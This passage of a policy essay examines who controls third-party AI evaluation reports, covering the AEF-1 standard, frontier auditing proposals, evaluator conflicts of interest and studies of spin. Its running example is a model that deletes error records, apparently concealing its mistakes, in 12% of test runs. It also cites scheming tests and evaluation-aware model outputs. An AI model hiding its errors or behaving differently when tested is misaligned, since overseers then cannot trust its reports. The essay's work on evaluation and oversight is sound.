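The developer also can't shorten or omit a finding that the evaluator publishes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Suppose outside evaluators test one model from each of 100 developers and find a serious fault in 30, and half of those 30 developers leave the fault out of their reports. Readers then see 85 developer reports that mention no serious fault, and 15 of them (about 18%) conceal one. Since readers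 can't tell which 15, they have reason to doubt the other 70 as well. If the evaluators always publish their findings, readers no longer have that reason to doubt the 70.

An evaluator that publishes its own report has to answer for its methods. If a developer summarizes an outside test in one paragraph, a critic cannot tell whether a weak claim comes from the test or from the summary. A full report lets other researchers check the scoring, and the evaluator's reputation suffers if they find a mistake.

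Supporters also expect publication to change what developers do before release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company expecting independent review may invest earlier in stronger safeguards. They cite tests by British and American government institutes that found problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model, but the developers might have fixed the same problems even if the findings had stayed private. Publication probably matters more when a fix is expensive or the launch is close. A developer that expects to see "24 of 200 runs" in print on launch day has a stronger reason to pay for a retest. It also has a stronger reason to hire a more lenient evaluator next time. This is why Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

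### The 2024 proposals

In 2024, researchers were still arguing about whether outsiders could safely test AI models. Longpre and colleagues explained in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the terms of service for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others often prohibited research into the models' weaknesses. A researcher who broke the terms could lose their account or face a lawsuit, even if the research was in the public interest.

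The post proposed two voluntary commitments. A company offering a legal safe harbour would promise not to sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed established rules for disclosing security flaws, and one offering a technical safe harbour would promise not to suspend their accounts. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, even for conventional security research. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

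These protections covered only models that companies had already released, so they did not give anyone access to a snapshot. Another complaint that year was that companies barely used outside evaluators before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, then appeared to get no further special access for some time. Evaluators who struggled to get access were in a poor position to demand publication rights too.

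### What AEF-1 requires

By December 2025, evaluators had begun to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard with a checklist. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has described how it complies on access, conflicts of interest, evaluator autonomy, transparency and sensitive information.

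To ensure independence, AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. One question on its checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that this question misses recent jobs and pending offers. A developer can still pay for an evaluation. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. It never accepts funding that depends on its results.

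The access condition is about whether the evaluator had enough access to judge the model's risks. SecureBio tries to test a snapshot as close as possible to the product customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety training or filters, to learn what the model could do if someone got around them. It discloses which version it used for each test, and if its access was too limited to judge some risk, it says so in its public report. An evaluator that follows this rule gives the caveat about the snapshot itself, so readers don't have to rely on the developer to say how much the version matters.

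Under the autonomy condition, SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Developers see the report before publication so they can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove. This review is much narrower than the approval clause in OpenAI's contract excerpts, which would let the company reject a text that contained no confidential information.

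To meet the transparency condition, SecureBio reports its results, the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and how long it had access. It also explains how any shortage of access or resources probably affected its judgement of the risk.

The condition on sensitive information lets SecureBio withhold protected intellectual property and material that could help someone cause harm. Developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". When SecureBio cuts something, it tells readers whether the cut materially affects its conclusions, which they couldn't judge from a blacked-out line.

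SecureBio lists its commitment to publish its own reports among practices that go beyond AEF-1, so an evaluator can apparently meet the standard without publishing a separate report. AEF-1 does more to protect the content of a report than to ensure that one is published. Even SecureBio's commitment covers only results "where public disclosure is appropriate", and SecureBio decides when that is.

The standard is also voluntary, and a developer that never signs it can still offer an evaluator a stricter contract. SecureBio has tested unreleased OpenAI models and published its own report on GPT-5.5. Either it had better terms than those in the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, or OpenAI chose not to block the report. Other early adopters include METR, which applied AEF-1 to its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce, which applied it to an evaluation on mental health.

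In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks companies to let evaluators keep "full editorial control" and release both their findings and their evidence. Companies could request cuts only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. But intellectual property is a broad category, and the letter limits it only with the words "critical interests".

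### Auditing the whole company

AEF-1 sets conditions for individual evaluations, while *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that outsiders examine whole companies. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though not every author endorses every claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information, which could include training processes, decision records and staff interviews.

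Access to training records would let outside auditors check a developer's explanation for a finding as well as the finding itself. When Anthropic attributed the behaviour of the Claude Opus 4 snapshot largely to a training fault, Apollo could retest the released model but not inspect the training. An auditor with that access could have checked whether a dataset was missing and what else had changed between the snapshot and the released model.

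Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels they rely less on information from the company and examine more of the organisation, and at the top level they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think the third and fourth are feasible yet.

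Even when an independent evaluator publishes separately, its report can depend heavily on the developer's statements, and readers may give it too much credit because of the evaluator's signature. Stating which of these levels applies would warn them, provided they knew what the levels meant.

Under the proposal, companies could correct factual errors through a structured process but could not unduly influence the conclusions. Every audit report would state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and the assumptions behind its conclusions. The conclusions would lapse automatically if an important assumption stopped being true. A finding about a snapshot could then not keep circulating as if it described a later model. A reassurance about the later model would also need revising if a retest contradicted it.

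The public might still see only part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, received the full report. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, and a board that has read the full findings can't claim ignorance later. But the public would have to trust that the published version represented the full report fairly.

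### What government evaluators advise

Government evaluators have published detailed advice on what a report should contain, but much less on who should control it. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for third-party evaluators on automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, record the exact model version, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on, and report the statistical uncertainty in their results. If a model's output during a test mentions that it might be under evaluation, evaluators should report that and discuss how it affects the result.

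Following this advice would make an evaluator's report much easier to check, but the guide leaves out the disputes where framing matters most. It does not cover the interpretation of results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as Apollo's scheming tests and the accounting example.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is broader. The AI Security Institute introduced it in July 2026 as "a case for maximum transparency". At a minimum, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish:

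- the purpose of the test and the uses of the model it is meant to inform;
- the method, and the model and settings tested;
- the uncertainty in the results and the limits on what they show;
- any potential conflicts of interest.

It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. The 12% rate in the accounting example is based on only 200 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 17%. If a second model deleted records in 14% of its 200 runs, that would be weak evidence that it was worse than the first. Publishing the interval makes it harder for anyone, including the evaluator, to headline a difference that may be due to chance.

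The institute would withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods that could help criminals, and test questions that might end up in later models' training data. Evaluators should still describe how they built and checked any dataset they keep secret. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the institute would give developers and trusted bodies more detail than the public.

The three reasons for withholding a finding do not include embarrassing the developer or revealing its commercial secrets. But the advice is for evaluators, who can't follow it if they have signed a contract that forbids disclosure. Governments have not settled what evaluators should share. In an earlier account of the network's discussions, the AI Security Institute wrote that this "remains an open question".

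### Evaluators have reasons to frame findings too

Readers of a signed report know whose judgement they are getting, but that judgement may also be biased. An alarming result can bring an evaluator attention, donations and more work. Staff who already believe AI is dangerous may choose the more frightening description of an ambiguous result and, like a developer, can do so without writing anything false.

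Suppose the evaluator in the accounting example had tried ten scenarios, with 200 runs of each. The model deleted error records in 24 runs of the first scenario and in 2 runs of each of the others. If the evaluator reports only the first scenario, the rate is 12%. Across all ten, it is 42 in 2,000, or about 2%. The higher figure is useful for finding out whether some situation brings out the behaviour, which is a fair thing to test. But readers who never hear about the other nine scenarios will probably think the behaviour is more common than it is.

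People who propose audits also have interests. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, leads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The Decoder reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million. One funder was the AI Underwriting Company. Two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues that audits would help insurers cover AI risks. AVERI has also taken donations from employees of leading AI companies, so its financial ties don't all favor the same interests.

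Evaluators can also have reasons to go easy on a developer. Bak-Coleman points out that they may want the developer to invite them back or hire them, and METR has acknowledged feeling this kind of pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore wants evaluators to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if they publish unflattering conclusions. Those measures would reduce the pressure to go easy on developers but would not address the temptation to exaggerate.

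Published methods are the most direct check on exaggeration, especially if the evaluator commits to them early. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice, by which it means that evaluators settle their experiments and draft the results report before they start work with the model. An evaluator that had listed all ten scenarios in advance could not quietly drop nine of them. Preregistration suits open-ended work less well, because evaluators need to be free to pursue anything odd they notice, but they can still say which tests they planned and which they added later.

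A printed response from the developer would supply much of the context that developers say outside reports lack. The evaluator would send the developer its draft, correct any factual errors, and print the developer's reply, unedited, in the same report. Anthropic could have used such a reply to explain the missing dataset, and Apollo could have answered that it had not tested the fix, without either needing the other's approval. SecureBio's published practices let developers request redactions but include no promise to print a reply, which seems a gap in an otherwise strict set of rules. The Forum comes closer in its letter, where it asks companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from those of company employees and other evaluators.

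Evaluators also need a policy on corrections. SecureBio publishes errata when it finds an error or changes its opinion. Apollo could publicly reword its Claude Opus 4 advice because it had its own report to put the new version in.

With these safeguards, an evaluator's framing is easier to challenge than a developer's, because the developer can usually rerun the test and publish its objections without anyone's permission.

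## The case that publication rights are not enough

An evaluator with full control of its text can still write only about what the developer let it see. Some critics therefore think most framing happens before anyone drafts a report. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the large developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. A publication right mainly affects the last two.

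### How an uncensored report can still mislead

Suppose five evaluators could test the accounting model, and the developer would let any of them publish without review. Only the two who specialise in deception would check the error log. The other three specialise in hacking or biology, and if the developer invites one of them, the public gets an honest, unredacted report that doesn't mention the log. This could happen without the developer intending it, for example if it was more worried about hacking.

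A short deadline can have the same effect. In the version of the example with ten scenarios, the model deleted error records in 12% of runs of one scenario and 1% of runs of each of the others. Suppose the evaluator has time for only 20 runs of one scenario, and picks it at random. It has about an 8% chance of seeing no deletions if it picks the revealing scenario (0.88 multiplied by itself 20 times), and about an 82% chance if it picks any other:

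0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74

So about three times in four, the evaluator would truthfully report seeing no deletions. A careful reader would notice that the test had 20 runs and discount the result, but a headline probably wouldn't include that number. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded very fast turnarounds and limited evaluators' access to details of their models.

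Access also determines which stages of development an evaluator can describe. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

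The developer may also decide whether outside testing happens at all. OpenAI's safety framework provides for independent evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities if the company decides a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a score of 25% for having outsiders replicate its evaluations.

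Kalkar and colleagues complain more broadly that developers' priorities, especially catastrophic risks, have set the agenda for the whole field. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most everyday harms from AI fall far below that threshold. A field organised this way, they write, "can appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms". Chowdhury runs a testing organisation that might gain from a broader market for evaluations, but there is other evidence that everyday harms get too little attention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 developers' release reports and 248 outside sources, and found the developers' reporting on issues such as bias, privacy and labour sparse and often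 superficial. The outside sources also show that evaluators can take up neglected questions, at least once a model is public.

The blog post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. An evaluator could publish every finding in full and still leave the burden of proof on the public.

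Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have boosted somewhat frightening results about what their models can do, through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards. An alarming capability can also advertise a powerful product. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) likewise write in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that companies selling AI help design evaluations that then serve both as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

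The least visible way a developer can influence evaluators is by deciding whether to invite them back. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing across model releases, and test aggressively without risking their access. A publication right covers only the second of these. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for one of those tests, and its staff co-authored the report, but no document shows that they ran the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed had at most partial independence.

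This evidence comes from public documents about a few projects, many of them short of resources, so it may not transfer neatly to a well-funded evaluator in California. But Adan and colleagues also draw on an argument that does: researchers who depend on industry for access feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them that access, even if nobody asks them to. Such pressure would leave no deleted sentence to find. METR gave unusually direct evidence of it by acknowledging that its need for good relations had affected its judgement calls.

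### Who tests and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the reports developers publish on their own models. It matched each evaluation to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, about seven per card, 68% were internal. That leaves about two outside evaluations per card, and the same evaluators recurred in different developers' cards. In some cases a developer had funded an evaluator that helped test its models. Funding for outside evaluation came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

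Developers ought to test their models a lot, so a high share of internal tests is not a fault in itself. The concentrated funding is more worrying, because two evaluators with the same funder may have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the mapping does not show that any funder changed a finding.

The study could trace only what evaluators and funders disclose, and its authors call it preliminary. It also starts from system cards, so the 519 evaluations exclude any that a developer left out of its card, and the study can't show how often developers omit outside findings. The count gives a short quiz the same weight as a month of open-ended testing, so the 68% figure doesn't show what share of the testing effort those evaluations took.

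### What happens after a finding is public

If publication were enough to hold developers to account, developers would usually respond when an outsider published a serious finding. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for such responses for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

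Most of those findings did not call for a response. Casper and his co-authors classified 211 as adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. They judged 179 of these to be significant risks, using criteria set in advance, and found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of them (86%). The 86% therefore applies only to the most serious findings, and the 154 make up about 14% of all the findings in the reports.

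A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company could fail this test without ignoring the finding. It might have fixed the problem quietly to avoid revealing a weakness to attackers, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. It might already have known about the problem from its own tests, or had good reason to think that the finding was wrong or that existing safeguards covered it.

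If developers had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 (43%) would remain unaddressed. If they had dealt with nine in ten, only about 15 (9%) would. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities and concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. This limited evidence still matters to readers, because if the accounting model's developer retrains it and says nothing, someone deciding whether to buy it has only the old figure of 24 in 200. Even a public response would not settle whether the problem was fixed, because retraining may only partly succeed, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

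Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and had taken binding action on only one of them.

All 449 reports were public, so the study is good evidence that publication often produces no visible response. It is weaker evidence that developers shape findings before publication, because its figures do not separate the findings of evaluators who depended on a developer for access from those of evaluators who did not, such as academics who tested public models without an invitation.

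### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, is meant to protect their independence from developers. Bak-Coleman considers that protection inadequate in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), and begins by tracing the money behind the AI Evaluator Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on AI risk. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, which Bak-Coleman counts among the movement's funders. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some evaluators have been attacked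 for such ties.

The test in METR's policy on conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published every detail of a conflict. Bak-Coleman borrows this test and suggests that readers would probably be wary if charities funded by oil investors had set up the organisations that inspect oil companies.

But none of these connections shows that an evaluator softened a finding. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* answered a similar criticism by pointing out that expertise is rare, so regulators in other fields also hire from the industries they oversee. The commenter preferred criticism of specific decisions, and thought it much better to criticize evaluators' fear of losing access than their associations. Bak-Coleman anticipates part of this reply and says the concern is with the structure and whether the public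 can trust it, whatever the individuals intend. This claim about legitimacy is easier to support than a claim that the findings are biased.

The second post, from December, has more specific complaints. AEF-1's checklist covers only current employment, while the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman notes that METR answered "No" to the employment question in its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed those talks itself, in the section Bak-Coleman links to. But a less forthcoming evaluator could have truthfully answered "No" and disclosed nothing more.

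AEF-1 rules out control of the evaluator by the developer whose model is under test, but it only requires a competitor's stake to be disclosed. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its embedded assessors was Goodfire, an interpretability company that Anthropic had invested in the year before. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire's assessment might be biased against OpenAI rather than in its favor, which would also mislead readers.

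Bak-Coleman also imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes funding from their father's charity, and receives a job offer from his sister during the evaluation. Their father has also invested in the company. No specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. An honest evaluator would presumably disclose it under the standard's general rule on conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues also praise AEF-1's guidance that evaluators should step aside if they or an immediate family member directly hold equity in the company. But a general rule leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as a conflict, and specific questions would make it harder to conveniently overlook one.

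The Forum could close most of these gaps by adding questions, including one about donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, which Bak-Coleman also lists. Future access is harder to address, because an evaluator that discloses its hope of being invited back still has the same reason to please the developer.

### Access, evidence and oversight

In September 2026, developers promised outside evaluators much deeper access, and Anthropic has since made arrangements with METR and the consultancy Accenture. This meets part of the criticism, because an evaluator inside the company can see more than the final model. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects that access alone doesn't make the results useful. An evaluator could spend months in a developer's office reading documents the developer had selected. Kalkar and colleagues quote a description of such work as "reviewing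 assertions with a stamp on them".

Outside evaluators may not have a clear claim to review. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. For example, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4 behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". An auditor would first have to ask which models, on which tests, and how large a difference would make the statement false.

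In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. That requires both good evidence and somebody able to act on it. Publishing a finding informs the public, but an evaluator that cannot also require a retest or a reply does not oversee the developer. The Belfer Center's 211 cases include only one binding action, which suggests that governments have rarely filled this gap.

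### Reducing the developer's control

Evaluators can refuse the developer's money, as SecureBio sometimes does. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to do no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Adan and colleagues count philanthropic grants as money the evaluator controls, because a model's provider can't withdraw them at will. They say free credits from a provider give only partial control. Bak-Coleman would ask where the philanthropists' money came from. Evaluators who refuse payment don't have to fear losing a fee, but they still need an invitation.

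The easiest remedy is for reports to disclose who chose the evaluator, who proposed the question, how long the work lasted and which requests the developer refused. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing, including the information they need, and that a neutral authority settle disputes over access. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result. This rule is clever because a developer that withheld its records could no longer expect a clean report. But even with disclosure, readers can't know what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

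Using several evaluators would help with that. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed more than one organisation, across a range of risks. In the example with five evaluators, inviting all five would have revealed the error log. Using several would help less if they shared a funder or a way of thinking. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture", since evaluators and company staff often move in the same social circles.

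The most ambitious proposal takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating. To avoid repeating this, Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a pooled fund. A separately governed administrator would choose a qualified evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The reserve could have paid for a retest of the final Claude Opus 4 before its release, though Anthropic would still have had to supply the model in time.

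Pooled funding depends on legislation and on a good supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe today's field as a small number of specialised private groups and a few government agencies. The administrator could also come under pressure from the industry that funds it. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company and an oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of the test's scope, result and limits. METR and SecureBio already publish more than that, so the public might learn less than it does now.

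Current law falls well short of a pooled fund. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that, from 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The auditors must be financially independent of the developers, but each developer still hires its own. MINT Research also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to ensure that qualified evaluators get adequate access, information and time. That addresses the short deadline in the accounting example, provided someone enforces the requirement for adequate time.

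Until such rules exist, the choice is often between a compromised arrangement and none. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four embedded assessors because nobody had forced the company to make them, but insisted that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Manheim argues more generally in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that evaluations are flawed but still useful, and that trusting them and ignoring them are both mistakes.

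This reply is convincing about bad news. If an evaluator that wants to be invited back reports that a model deleted its error records in 24 of 200 runs, readers have little reason to suspect that it exaggerated to please the developer. Reports of impressive capabilities are an exception, since a developer may be glad to see them published. Clean results deserve more suspicion than bad ones, because a narrow question, a short deadline or the hope of another invitation can each help produce them.

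## Whether added caveats change what readers conclude

Developers, evaluators and their critics all assume that the text around a finding changes what readers conclude from it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing this on system cards, for example by giving some readers an outside finding alone and others the same finding with the developer's explanation. The best evidence comes from medicine and accounting, where researchers have run similar experiments since the 2000s.

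A caveat can change readers' minds without misleading them. In the accounting example, suppose readers who see only "24 of 200 runs" expect the released model to delete error records in 12% of runs, while readers who also learn about the retraining expect 4%. If a retest finds 3%, the caveat has cut readers' error from 9 percentage points to 1, but if it finds 11%, the caveat has raised their error from 1 point to 7. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring only how far opinions moved. They also need to know the right answer, as they often do in medicine.

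### Experiments with texts about AI

The closest experiment on AI tested the effect of anthropomorphic wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. When results for the two technologies were combined, the data favoured little or no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

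Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result on testing is less reliable because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading.

So replacing "hid its mistakes" with "removed log entries" may matter less than leaving the finding out. But Hou and colleagues kept the substance of the two versions the same, whereas this change alters the claim as well as the tone, because it drops the suggestion that the model was covering something up.

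General disclaimers may also have little effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes an experiment with disclaimers on passages of advice. Across 378 ratings, average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. They rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. A routine warning that test results may not reflect real use would resemble these disclaimers. A developer's statement that it has since retrained the model is more specific, so it might have more effect.

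Two other studies are relevant to where caveats are placed. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public used either a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits or a longer report. Those with the card finished faster and did better work, though some found it too simple for complex decisions. The policy specialists interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* (2026) wanted clear takeaways because policymakers have little time to piece together technical results. Neither study compared summaries that favoured different conclusions, but they suggest that many people would rely on a summary if they had one. This matters for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic left Apollo's advice out of the summary of its alignment chapter on the model.

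### Spin in cancer abstracts and health news

Experiments on readers are rare even in medicine. The systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* covered 35 reports on spin, only two of which examined its effect on readers' interpretation.

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used abstracts from published cancer trials that made the treatment look beneficial even though the trial's main result was not statistically significant. The researchers rewrote each abstract without the spin, then randomly gave each of 300 clinicians an original or a rewritten version. The clinicians knew research well, since they had written up trials, run them or reviewed grant applications. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* lists some of the spin techniques, such as failing to identify the main outcome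 and reporting only the secondary outcomes that had turned out well.

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, ran a similar experiment with the public. They prepared versions without spin of 30 real news stories about drug studies. In three trials, 900 members of an online community for patients and caregivers each read one story.

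In all these trials, readers scored from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The last column of the table divides the difference by the typical spread of readers' scores, which makes the trials easier to compare. The clinicians' figure in that column comes from Shinohara and colleagues' *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (2017).

| Readers and text | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Difference in standard deviations |
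|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians, cancer abstracts | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) | 0.24 |
| 300 patients and caregivers, news of animal and laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) | about 0.7 |
| 300 patients and caregivers, news of early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) | about 0.7 |
| 300 patients and caregivers, news of later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) | about 0.9 |

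Spin swayed patients and caregivers three to four times as much as clinicians. Boutron and colleagues suggest that this is because clinicians have more practice interpreting research, and because the abstracts they read contain less spin and more data than news stories. Clinicians rated the trials with spin as less rigorous than those without it (4.5 against 5.1), but still thought better of the treatments.

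The spin in these texts resembles a developer's selection and wording of results, but it is easier to identify. A trial normally has a main outcome, so a reviewer can check whether the conclusion matches it. Scheming tests have no agreed main outcome, so evaluators and developers can disagree in good faith about whether a result of 12% in an artificial scenario is alarming.

The 2019 trials also come closer to testing caveats than you would expect from their titles, because the researchers both removed spin and added cautions in all 30 rewritten stories. We therefore can't tell from the results how much each change contributed. The standard caution for animal and laboratory studies was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested this way win approval for use in patients. Readers of those stories still gave the treatment 5.8 out of 10. The scale was not a literal probability, but that rating looks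 far too hopeful, even though the rewriting had moved readers closer to the truth.

These cautions weakened the good news they accompanied, whereas a developer's caveats usually weaken bad news. A patient hoping for a cure may resist a caution that a worried reader of a system card would welcome. The readers were also an unusual group, drawn from about 81,000 people invited, and most were women over 50.

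### A plain result beside an overstated conclusion

Shinohara and colleagues randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care doctors to read psychiatric trial abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion. The abstracts in both groups stated the main outcome and its result. The overstated conclusions made almost no difference to how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was (0.07 points out of 10, interval −0.28 to 0.42). The doctors also rated the overstated conclusions as about one point less valid.

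This resembles a system card that quotes the evaluator's result in full and then adds the developer's interpretation, as Anthropic did with Apollo's advice. It suggests that readers can resist a slanted interpretation if they can also see the plain result. But the doctors could find the contradiction within a single paragraph, whereas a reader of a system card can't check a claim such as "we have since retrained it" against anything on the page. Some of the overstatement was also mild. One conclusion said that an exercise programme did not relieve hot flushes, then mentioned possible small improvements in sleep.

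Readers also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues reanalysed the same experiment in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (2019). Of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion and finished the survey, 127 (44%) rated its validity at least 5 out of 10. Doctors who had led clinical research were better at marking such conclusions down, but they also gave sound ones lower ratings. Of these doctors, 47 of 94 (50%) gave a sound conclusion 5 or more, compared with 112 of 187 other doctors (60%). Experienced readers of system cards might likewise dismiss a developer's good explanations along with its bad ones.

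### Emphasis and warnings in company reports

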